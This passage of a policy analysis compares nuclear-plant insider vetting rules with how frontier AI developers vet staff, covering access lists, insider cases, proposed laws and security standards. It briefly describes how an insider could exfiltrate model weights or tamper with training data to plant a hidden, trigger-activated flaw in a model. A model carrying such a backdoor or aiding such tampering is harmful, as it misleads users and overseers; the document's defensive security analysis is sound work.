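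In the guide, a passive insider only provides information, an active insider helps outside attackers by opening a door or creating a diversion, and an active violent insider personally damages equipment or attacks staff. All three can study the plant, pick the weakest target and wait for a convenient moment.

Under section 73.56(j), a licensee must keep a list of the people who may enter each vital area without an escort, and must update and reapprove it at least every 31 days. The manager or supervisor who directs a person's work must confirm that the person still needs to enter that area, and a possible future need is not enough. People who might have to respond to an emergency can stay on the list even if they rarely go in, but a supervisor must still review their need every 31 days.

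Shortening the list of people who can enter a vital area lowers the risk without any judgment about their character. Suppose that one approved worker in 10,000 is willing to do harm, and that this willingness is unrelated to the worker's job. If 1,000 people are on the list, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 percent. With 100 people, it falls to about 1 percent. These numbers are hypothetical. The people who remain on a short list may also be the ones who know the equipment best.

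Under the 2026 proposal's six-month review interval, an unnecessary permission would last three months on average if nobody removed the name before the next review, compared with about two weeks now.

**Searches.** The searches at the entrance limit what an insider can bring in, whatever the background check found.

**Checks on equipment.** Armed officers must patrol, at random times, accessible areas that contain equipment from the "target sets" a saboteur would have to defeat. A licensee may replace the patrols with surveillance and tamper detection that alert the guards quickly enough. On their rounds each shift, operators also look for signs of tampering, such as misaligned valves, cut wires and objects inside machinery. The guide asks licensees to pay special attention to equipment that someone could disable on the spot without anyone in the control room noticing.

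The guide uses the term "critical group" for people in sensitive jobs, who already have more frequent checks. It suggests that licensees consider extending their programs to staff who choose workers for random drug tests or know when the tests will take place. If a critical group member's repeat checks are overdue, the licensee can move that person to less sensitive work until the checks are complete. The guide also lists as preferable a face-to-face psychological interview with someone trained to look for early signs of insider behavior, although there is little evidence that interviewers can recognize these signs.

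The table shows how the physical measures apply to the two cases of deliberate damage. Working in pairs is the Belgian regulator's measure and is not among the main elements of the NRC guide.

| Measure | Fuel at Surry | Turbine at Doel 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Access list based on current need | Could have helped if the trainees had no work in the fuel building | Little help if the culprit worked in the area |
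| Search at the entrance | Unlikely to help, since a caustic chemical is not a weapon or explosive | No help, since the culprit only had to open a valve |
| Checks on equipment | An inspection found the damage before the fuel was used | Too slow, because the oil drained in 37 minutes |
| Working in pairs | No help, because two people acted together | Could have stopped one person acting alone |

Equipment checks work best when there is a delay between the tampering and the harm. Many safety systems at a nuclear plant stand idle until an emergency, so a patrol or an operator may find a closed valve on a backup pump well before anyone needs the pump. At Doel the harm began at once. Bens said the oil alarm had worked, but the drain was so large that a lot of oil had already escaped by the time it sounded. Only a measure that prevented or interrupted the tampering, such as a lock or a second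 person, could have saved the turbine.

These measures don't require the licensee to know what a worker is thinking, so they can still work after every check on the person has failed. They are weakest against people whose jobs take them to the equipment every day. An operator has a good reason to be next to a safety pump and knows which changes colleagues would notice. The guide also warns against relying on barriers to make up for lenient vetting, because if a licensee lets someone with questionable behavior keep access, protection depends entirely on locks, searches and patrols.

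### What a record without radiological sabotage proves

No publicly known act of sabotage has caused a release of radiation from a US commercial nuclear power plant. The American cases in Resner's slides for the NRC include no such release, and the sabotage at Surry damaged unused fuel. Failed or abandoned attempts may have stayed secret, but a serious release would be very hard to hide.

A simple calculation called the rule of three shows how much a record of zero events can prove. Let *p* be the chance of a successful act of radiological sabotage at one reactor in one year. If this chance is constant and each reactor-year is independent, the probability of no event in *N* reactor-years is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

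(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

Today's 95 US reactors would accumulate 2,000 reactor-years in about 21 years. If no event occurred in 2,000 reactor-years, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate would be 3/2,000, or 0.0015 events per reactor per year. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no event would be less than 5 percent.

At the upper bound of 0.0015 per reactor-year, 95 reactors would have about one successful act of sabotage every seven years. The true rate is probably far lower, but 2,000 reactor-years without successful sabotage are too few to show that. Another 2,000 without any would only halve the bound.

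The assumptions are also questionable. The threat changed after 2001, and one attack may encourage others, as the NRC warned licensees after Surry. The result also depends on what counts as an event. By 2014, Belgium's seven reactors had run for roughly 240 reactor-years with no radiological sabotage, but with one very costly act of non-radiological sabotage.

Even if the bound were much lower, it would not show that vetting was responsible. The number of successful attacks depends on how many people want to attack a plant, how many of them vetting stops, and how many of the rest fail because of guards, access limits or the reactor's design. In the table, three very different hypothetical situations produce the same expected result over 2,000 reactor-years.

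| Hypothetical situation | People who intend sabotage | Stopped by vetting | Share of the rest stopped by other defenses | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective vetting | 20 | 95% | 90% | 0.1 |
| Useless vetting, very strong other defenses | 20 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| Useless vetting, almost no attempts | 1 | 0% | 90% | 0.1 |

Each situation has about a 90 percent chance of no successful sabotage, so the actual record fits all three equally well. US plants had no known radiological sabotage before the 1991 rule either, so the history of the rules does not help distinguish between the three situations.

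More common events would be better evidence. Licensees could send reviewing officials realistic test files with hidden problems and count how many the officials catch. They could also arrange harmless changes to equipment, after telling safety staff, and measure how long patrols and operators take to notice. These tests would measure vetting and the other defenses separately, though they would not show how many people want to attack a plant.

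## How AI developers vet staff, and what governments have proposed

Frontier AI developers have no equivalent of section 73.56. Each company decides which employees to check, how thoroughly and how often, and publishes little about the results. In June 2026 the federal government offered to help with vetting, but companies do not have to accept.

### What an insider could do

The most obvious danger is that an employee copies the model weights. Whoever has the copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer has no reliable way to get the copy back.

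Copying a model's weights takes time because the files are large. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A connection that carries 1 gigabit per second could send them out in about four and a half hours. If the company capped outbound traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than 18 days, and security staff would have a much better chance of noticing it. The cap would not stop someone who could copy the weights to a portable drive and carry it out of the building.

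Training methods are easier to leak because a researcher can remember the main idea behind a new technique and explain it to a competitor. Limits on data transfers do little to prevent this.

An insider who can change the training data, or the rules for scoring a model's answers, could also make the model less safe or give it a hidden flaw that only certain requests trigger. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, warn that tampering during development could lead to false or misleading outputs. This would matter most if the government used the model for intelligence analysis or military operations.

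Some employees could do harm without stealing or changing anything. Internal models are typically more capable and less restricted than the public versions, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a biological weapon may read its answers while doing that work.

### Cases at technology companies

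In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had uploaded confidential files about Google's AI chips and data center software to a personal account while he was secretly involved with technology companies in China. They also said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, which made him appear to be at work when he was abroad.

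A case at OpenAI is still undecided. In October 2026 federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, and charged him over a recording device in an executive conference room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI staff had found the device on about September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the government's other allegations:

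- Security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it.
- On October 5 he went in and appeared to look behind the television.
- The same day he left a bag in another room, and security staff found a similar device in it along with his wallet and ID.
- Before the device was installed, he had used a workplace software tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars.

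If the last allegation is true, his questions resemble the unusual interest in matters outside a person's job that nuclear plants train workers to report. But he allegedly put them to software, so a coworker would not have heard them, and only someone who checked the logs could have noticed a pattern.

A judge first held Alfozan without bail as a flight risk. Prosecutors had pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On November 24 the same judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, and three friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

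The defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that the defendant stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that they have since asked a judge to send him back to jail. He is charged with trying to intercept conversations, not with espionage, and is presumed innocent.

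In an older case, a foreign government recruited an employee at Twitter, which was not an AI developer. A federal jury convicted the former manager of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia after he took bribes to pass on information about users, according to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*. His job gave him access to user data.

None of these cases is known to involve copied model weights or sabotaged training, but that is only mildly reassuring. Spilled chemicals and a drained turbine are hard to miss, whereas copying a file leaves the original intact, so a company with poor logs might never learn that it happened.

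### What the companies disclose

Leading developers publish policies for managing the most serious risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of these, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. One common element is information security to keep unauthorized people from accessing model weights, but this does not by itself prevent misuse by employees with authorized access.

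Anthropic was unusually frank about the limits of its insider protections in its policy of May 2025, version 2.2. Under its ASL-3 security standard, which it first applied that month, the company promised protection against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people without access to the systems that process model weights. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or those working for a state, though Anthropic may well have had some controls against them.

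*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites data from the labor market data company Revelio Labs on job advertisements. Anthropic had 33 openings related to insider threats in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had 22 in 2026, up from nine in 2025. Both companies are growing quickly and advertised jobs may go unfilled, so the figures are better evidence of concern about insider threats than of protection against them.

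One of the OpenAI jobs is for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance. In early 2024, according to Huxiu, OpenAI asked for three years' experience in a similar role. The investigator would look for threats in computer logs, access records and interviews, and work with human resources, legal and IT. The tools include software that monitors for sensitive data leaving the company and flags sudden changes in a user's behavior. Anthropic's internal risk staff conduct sensitive interviews.

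OpenAI also put a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA) on its board in 2024, and Anthropic recruited a former deputy director of the CIA to an advisory council in 2025. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes this hiring as a response to foreign spying.

A company that hires investigators may still have had poor controls before. Five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) said some OpenAI employees had raised concerns about its security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. After Alfozan's arrest, researchers called for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information, according to DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026).

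Companies say much less about the vetting itself. Mitch and colleagues noted in 2025 that some developers had reportedly begun to vet staff against theft, but that details were limited. There still appears to be no public account of these basic points:

- which jobs require more than an ordinary pre-employment check
- whether the company repeats the checks, and how often
- who makes the decision, and whether that person can overrule a manager who wants to hire someone
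- how many people fail, and whether they can appeal

AI developers can reasonably keep some details of their vetting secret, as nuclear licensees can with their access criteria. But the minimum checks at a nuclear plant are in a public regulation, and the NRC publishes drug testing results for the whole industry. By contrast, an outsider cannot compare even roughly how two AI developers vet their staff.

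### Memorandum 11

President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security is the clearest federal statement on vetting AI staff. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI technologies. The partnerships "may include" help with "personnel vetting," as well as sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises that simulate attacks, and better protection for data centers.

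The memorandum does not say which employees the government would check, what would disqualify them or who would make the final decision. A company can decline to take part, and an agency can set up a partnership that offers no vetting. The memorandum must comply with existing law, so it cannot give AI companies the access to FBI records that Congress gave nuclear licensees by statute.

The agencies had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to develop the partnerships. There appears to be no public evidence that they have vetted any company's staff under the memorandum. Some of the work could be secret, since the memorandum calls for a classified annex.

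The offer came during a dispute over foreign employees. On June 12, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign staff, until the department lifted the requirement on June 30. According to Just Security, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

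### Federal bills and state laws

The main proposals in Congress and the states regulate how companies manage risk overall and largely leave it to them to vet individuals. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government. The largest developers would also have to hire federally licensed outside verifiers to assess whether their governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

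*The Frontier Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk in terms of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A verifier could reasonably ask how a company vets people who could help cause such an incident. It is harder to predict whether the verifier would reject a weak program, because these provisions do not set a minimum background check.

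A more intrusive proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), appeared in November. It would place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models and give them full access to facilities and models. It cites the oversight of nuclear plants and large banks as examples. The examiners would check whether safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse, but the proposal has no requirements for vetting employees.

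OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* singles out the approaches of three states: California, New York and Illinois. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. A recurring requirement is that developers write and update a safety framework.

California's SB 53 comes closest to addressing the insider problem. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized transfer or modification by "internal or external parties." A company must therefore address insiders, but it can choose whether to use access limits, monitoring, background checks or a mixture.

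Other California laws make vetting harder. Employers may not ask about criminal history on an initial job application. If a company pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background, it must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. In Senate testimony cited by Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, said these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence. A company that suspects a candidate of working for a foreign intelligence service would not want to show that person the evidence.

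The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on access, or that Congress could override the state procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would make espionage checks easier, but an innocent applicant would have less chance to correct a mistake than a nuclear applicant has with an FBI record.

### RAND's four models

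Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to improve security at AI developers. Three would enforce common standards, and the fourth relies on companies to regulate themselves with help from the government.

| Model | Who takes part | Who checks | RAND's security rating | What it includes on staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Developers of high-risk models, by law | A federal regulator | High | Developers of riskier models assess weaknesses in their personnel practices |
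| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want federal agencies as customers | Outside assessors and a federal office | Medium | Left to later standards |
| Industry certification | Developers that join | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Medium-low | Left to later standards |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that want help | No common system | Low | Government help with background checks |

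Under the government-enforced model, the strictest rules would apply to developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies would submit a security plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and undergo inspections and simulated attacks by the government. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, and the regulator could halt training. This arrangement resembles the NRC's relationship with its licensees, although the regulator would still have to write the standards for staff.

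The study's detailed vetting proposals are part of the self-regulation model. The government could investigate employees and grant them security clearances, which would exclude foreign citizens. It could instead run selected checks without granting a clearance, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, but this would need new legal authority. Or a company could submit names to be checked against government databases and get back a pass or fail.

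The pass-fail option would be the least intrusive and probably the quickest, but it would catch only people the government already suspects. It would also give the company much less information to judge than a nuclear reviewing official gets from a full file. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that databases can flag the wrong people and miss insiders who act out of carelessness or for money. They also expect problems with privacy, cost and a backlog of government investigations.

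The security ratings in the table are the researchers' judgments, because there was too little public data to measure which systems work best. Their 17 interviews, held in early 2025, included relatively few current employees of AI developers. Their evidence against relying on companies' own assurances is stronger. The Defense Department had allowed contractors to certify their own compliance, but when it audited a sample of them in 2019, it found that some lacked required protections such as multifactor authentication.

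### How others have used the nuclear comparison

RAND uses nuclear regulation as one of its case studies to show how a regulator can inspect companies, publish violations and revoke a license, but its examples for vetting are chemical plants and ports. Chemical plants once had to have workers screened against the government's terrorist database, and the program identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism before its legal authority expired in 2023. Port workers undergo identity, criminal history and terrorism checks. In both programs, the government rather than the employer has done the screening.

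The researchers are also cautious about the comparison. They say strict regulation may be justified if AI could cause harm on the scale of a nuclear accident, but that there is little precedent to show how a security failure at an AI company would harm society.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation, finance and other fields. The median score was 18 percent. The criteria cover risk management in general, so a low score does not mean that a company's staff vetting is poor.

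Just Security offers the most specific plan for vetting AI staff, based on export controls and government clearances. Under this plan, most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government lists. People who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also answer questions about their travel, finances and contacts in certain countries. The few who could move raw model weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including continuous checks. The SL5 Task Force, which is writing a standard for protecting AI systems, similarly proposes vetting that depends on a person's access.

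Nuclear plants also scale checks to a person's access, with stricter checks for their most sensitive jobs, but neither the RAND study nor the Just Security article examines the nuclear access authorization program. There seem to be few published arguments for or against using that program at an AI developer, and no public trial of it at one.

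## Whether the nuclear model would work at an AI developer

An AI developer could write a copy of the nuclear access authorization program within months, but its parts would not all work equally well. Some rely on a federal statute or a regulator that AI companies lack, and others address dangers that matter more in a control room than in an office.

### Deciding who needs vetting

The best starting point for an AI developer is the part of the nuclear rule that covers people who could harm a plant electronically from any location. The company would vet anyone who can copy model weights, alter training data, change security systems or give these permissions to others. That would include a research engineer who works from home but not a receptionist at headquarters.

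The list would have to include contractors. According to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. Nuclear licensees hold contractors to the same standard as employees. An AI developer would need the right to hold the cloud companies that host its models to a similar standard, but some of these companies are much larger than the developer and may refuse.

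Software would make one task in the nuclear model easier. Plant supervisors must confirm every 31 days who still needs to enter each vital area. Computer systems can record when each person last used a permission, so an AI developer could automatically cancel any that had gone unused for 31 days. Indirect routes to the model weights are harder to find, because an engineer who cannot open the weight files may still be able to change the program that reads them.

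*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with input from security staff at leading developers, would assign every job to one of five levels and review the assignments each year. Only people at the highest level could enter the most secure rooms without an escort, and they would have to go in pairs. This focuses effort on the jobs where an insider could do the most harm. The main objection is that researchers often need broad access to find out why a training run is failing, so managers would be tempted to classify jobs too low.

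### Background checks

Identity and employment checks would transfer most easily. They could expose an applicant who uses someone else's identity, which is a risk for companies that hire remotely. US prosecutors have brought several cases over North Korean workers who got remote technology jobs this way.

Credit and criminal checks suit the AI workforce less well. Just Security cites a survey in which 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had done their undergraduate studies in China. An American credit report or court search reveals little about someone who arrived two years ago. Nuclear investigators may document a failed attempt to obtain foreign credit information and proceed without it, but at an AI developer this exception could apply to many of the people with the most sensitive access.

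Questions about a person's current ties would be more useful. US arms export rules let some employers screen foreign staff for "substantive contacts," such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business there, instead of excluding them by nationality. Thiergart and colleagues propose that all staff complete a private version of the SF-86, the government's clearance questionnaire. At the top two levels, the company would also interview employees and their references.

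None of this would reliably stop a foreign state from recruiting someone with a clean record, or from threatening that person's parents. Martin and Mercer (2025) report in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* that most known human insiders became active after joining the organization. Known cases may underrepresent well-trained infiltrators, who are less likely to be caught. Even so, these cases are a good reason to put more effort into the years after hiring.

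Nuclear workers must report their own arrests. AI staff should also have to report approaches from foreign governments. The company should promise to help anyone under threat, because an engineer who expects to be fired for reporting a threat has a strong reason to stay silent.

A statute gives nuclear licensees access to FBI records, and AI developers appear to have no equivalent. Congress could pass one, but the benefit might be small because a recruited engineer is unlikely to have an American arrest record.

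Information about contacts with foreign intelligence services would help more, and only the government has much of it. With new legal authority, the selected government checks that Mitch and colleagues describe could cover foreign nationals, and the company could still decide who gets access. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be enough against the most capable states.

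### Psychological and drug tests

A psychological test would be no better at detecting intent at an AI developer than it is at a nuclear plant. Spies and thieves are rare, so nearly everyone the test flagged would be harmless. Martin and Mercer cite evidence that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of harmful insider behavior, but the risk is so small to begin with that a slight increase is a poor reason to reject anyone.

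Psychological testing makes the most sense for the few people who could release a dangerous model on their own, since a severe delusion in one of them could have terrible consequences. But requiring a second person to approve the release would address that danger more directly, without asking anyone about their fears and family conflicts.

Disability law would also make a testing program hard to start. At first, most people with access would be existing employees, and the company would have no federal rule to justify examining them all. The company would do better to skip routine testing and request an evaluation only when someone's conduct gives specific grounds for one.

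Random drug testing is the weakest candidate for adoption. An impaired reactor operator can cause harm within minutes, whereas an impaired researcher would mostly write bad code that colleagues can catch. Random testing would also reveal little about whether someone is dishonest or vulnerable to pressure. At the nuclear rate of 50 percent, a company with 1,000 covered people would run 500 tests a year. If those people failed as rarely as nuclear licensee employees did in 2018, the company would find about one violation. AI staff might fail more often, since they have not chosen an industry known for drug testing.

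California law also generally bars employers from penalizing off-duty marijuana use, and the state's courts have accepted random testing mainly for safety-sensitive jobs. An AI developer could reasonably test armed guards and people who work on high-voltage equipment in data centers, and test others only for cause.

### Observation of work on a computer

A coworker at a nuclear plant can see that a mechanic is standing beside the wrong pump, but an engineer at an AI developer looks the same whether opening the right file or the wrong one. The engineer may also be working from home in another city. Video calls would not help much, because a supervisor cannot see what the engineer is doing on a second screen.

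An AI developer would have to rely more on computer logs. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on the sabotage of AI models, recommends tamper-proof logs, strict access controls and insider threat programs. Just Security calls for logs of staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can generate sensitive information that nobody has stored in a file. Security staff could search these logs for specific acts, such as a large data transfer or repeated questions about systems outside a person's job.

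Coworkers would still notice things that no log contains, such as unexplained wealth or a remark about taking the weights to a new employer. They should know whom to tell. A company could introduce this part of the nuclear program quickly and at little cost.

The difficulty is deciding what people should report. The federal security catalog that Thiergart and colleagues build on cites evidence that disgruntlement and conflicts with coworkers often precede some kinds of insider crime. Many employees who think their company is taking too many risks also show these signs. Unusual interest in other people's work is a warning sign at a plant, but many researchers get their ideas that way. They also keep in touch with friends at rival companies and former classmates abroad.

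A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. Staff would have to report specific acts, such as attempting to copy weights, using someone else's login, turning off logging or hiding payments from a foreign organization. They would not have to report colleagues' opinions about the company's leaders or its safety record. The company would miss some early warnings, but it would get fewer reports about people who merely disagree with their managers.

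### Whistleblowing

A nuclear worker who fears retaliation can take a safety concern to the NRC, and federal law protects workers who do. AI employees have no comparable regulator, and their employers have sometimes discouraged criticism. In 2024 OpenAI released most former employees from exit agreements that had barred them from criticizing the company and put their vested equity at risk. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, cites the dispute as an example of how restrictive agreements can suppress dissent.

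California's SB 53 bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else has to rely on more general laws.

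A federal law might weaken even this protection. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says a bipartisan draft released that week would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Mitch and colleagues outline three compliance systems, and they list whistleblower protections only for the one the government enforces.

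Stricter monitoring would also risk flagging whistleblowers, because an employee who downloads test results for a state official leaves the same traces as a thief. The company could reduce this risk by naming an outside recipient for safety complaints and providing a secure way to send documents there. It could also treat weights differently from documents, since hardly anyone needs a copy of the weights to prove a safety complaint.

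AI employees, unlike nuclear workers, have no regulator to turn to. An outside review would therefore matter even more at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant when someone who has recently raised a safety concern is about to permanently lose access.

### Shared records and appeals

An engineer fired for trying to copy model weights can apply to a competitor the next week, and the former employer may confirm only the dates of employment for fear of a lawsuit. A shared record would let the competitor find out why the engineer was fired. Since few companies build the most capable models, a small database could cover most of the field. It would probably save less work than the nuclear database, which mainly helps plants that repeatedly hire the same contractors.

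Legal risks are the main obstacle. Antitrust officials might treat a list shared by rivals as an agreement not to hire certain people. In 2010 the Justice Department required Google, Apple and four other companies to end agreements not to recruit one another's staff. Laws on consumer reports might also apply and give people the right to see and dispute their entries.

According to Mitch and colleagues, AI companies already exchange information on vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The Forum could run a database of only confirmed acts, such as attempted theft, and delete each entry after a fixed period of no more than five years. Nuclear licensees must keep records of an access denial for at least five years, according to the eCFR text.

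Appeals would matter more once companies shared records. An engineer who wrongly loses access can probably find another good job if there is no shared database, but with one, every major developer would see the record. Foreign employees have even more to lose, because someone on an H-1B work visa who is dismissed usually has 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

Few AI engineers belong to a union, so most could go to arbitration only if the company offered it. The company would not have to keep someone it distrusts near the weights during the appeal, because it could suspend the engineer's access, as nuclear licensees do, and assign them other work.

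Secret evidence is harder to deal with. If the government warns a company about an engineer's foreign contacts, the engineer may never learn what the warning contained. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could check the evidence for mistakes, such as confusing two people with the same name. That would be much better than no review, but the engineer still could not answer an accusation in detail.

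### Audits, inspectors and the missing license

A company could have its vetting audited without a new law. An independent auditor could repeat some reference calls, compare access lists with people's actual work, and read cases in which a manager asked for an exception. This check is weaker because the company chooses the auditor and can keep the report secret. The company could publish simple counts, such as the number of overdue checks, without helping a spy.

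AI developers could also test their defenses more realistically than nuclear plants can, for example by having a trusted employee try to smuggle out a dummy file as large as the real weights. Mitch and colleagues list such tests among the security measures that lack detailed standards. They also describe an eight-month exercise in which a federal team attacked a government agency's network as a foreign state's hackers would.

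Tests like these would let an AI developer estimate its detection rate. If security staff caught 18 of 20 attempts, the estimate would be 90 percent, though with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. No one has even that rough an estimate of how well nuclear vetting detects saboteurs.

No federal inspector checks how AI developers vet their staff. The closest existing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that every major US developer had joined CAISI's voluntary evaluations by May 2026, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers this too small to assess even the models systematically.

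Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. These evaluators could review access decisions much as NRC inspectors do if their mandate included personnel files.

AI developers also have no operating license for an agency to suspend. The government can apply pressure in other ways. In June 2026, it used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, and Just Security warns that the government could do the same to any company's future models. But an export order is a poor substitute for a license with published conditions. The June order, for example, restricted people by nationality, regardless of how carefully Anthropic had vetted them.

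For AI developers, the lack of an inspector probably matters more than the lack of a license. A nuclear company is unlikely to lose its license over one lenient access decision, but it knows that someone from outside will regularly read its files.

### Theft that leaves the original in place

The inspection at Surry found the damaged fuel before anyone used it, but discovering a theft of model weights does not recover the copy. An AI developer therefore has to prevent copying, or slow it enough for someone to intervene.

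Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights on an isolated network, physically limit how much data can leave, and let only tested and digitally signed code run where the weights are. Staff could connect only from secured rooms, so the people with the most sensitive access could not do that work from home. These restrictions would slow research. Thiergart and colleagues also concede in their draft that its data limits may prevent companies from training one model across several sites.

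Experts seem to prioritize such measures over vetting. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked ways to improve AI security. They ranked confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is using it, fourth in importance and tamper-proof hardware for weights eighth. Personnel vetting was among the priorities but did not make the top ten. The group was small, and several of the researchers work for companies that could profit from the recommendations.

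Technical measures cannot replace vetting entirely. They do little to protect training methods that researchers can remember, and a dishonest administrator could weaken them.

Rivals can also learn from a model without an insider's help through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. They may be able to collect those answers as ordinary customers, and vetting insiders does not prevent that. The White House memorandum lists "malicious distillation attacks" as a threat that its partnerships with AI companies should address. But distillation does not reproduce a model's weights, and outsiders cannot use it on a model they cannot query. Vetting is therefore most valuable before a model is released.

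### The workload for 1,000 people

Suppose an AI developer has 200 people who can copy weights or change security systems, and 800 with narrower access. If it applied the strict nuclear cycle to the first group and the ordinary cycle to the second, its yearly workload would be as follows.

| Yearly task | 200 people with sensitive access | 800 people with narrower access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
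| Criminal-history rechecks | 67 | 160 | 227 |
| Credit rechecks | 67 | 160 | 227 |
| Psychological reassessments | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Supervisor reviews | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The first group has criminal-history and credit rechecks every three years and a psychological reassessment every five. The second group has criminal-history and credit rechecks every five years. Under the NRC's 2026 proposal, the company would need only 200 criminal-history rechecks a year in total and no credit rechecks.

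These tasks would take about 820 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job, if a combined criminal and credit recheck took two hours, a psychological reassessment three hours and a supervisor's review 15 minutes. First-time checks would be a bigger burden at a growing company. If the workforce grew by half in a year and 150 of the original staff left, the company would have to vet 650 newcomers.

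The workload is small partly because the rechecks are infrequent and shallow. A foreign state could recruit an engineer the day after a check, and the company would not check again for up to three years, and even then it would look for arrests and debts. Thiergart and colleagues propose rescreening every 13 months at the highest level and every 18 months at the lowest. If the first group were at the highest level and everyone else at the lowest, the company would do about 718 rescreenings a year.

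A two-person rule would cost far more than the rechecks. If each of the 200 people spent two hours a week on tasks that required a second person, the company would need about 19,200 extra hours over 48 working weeks, equal to 10 full-time jobs. The company would therefore have a good reason to give fewer people such access, which would also lower the risk. If one person in 10,000 were willing to do harm, the chance that the group included at least one such person would fall from about 2 percent with 200 people to 0.5 percent with 50.

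### What companies could adopt voluntarily

Most of the program could begin without an act of Congress. The table lists the main change each part would need and who could introduce it.

| Part | Main change from the nuclear version | Who could introduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cover digital permissions, including those of cloud and contract staff | A single company |
| Background check | Add questions about foreign ties | A single company, but FBI and intelligence checks need the government |
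| Psychological assessment | Use only when conduct gives cause | A single company |
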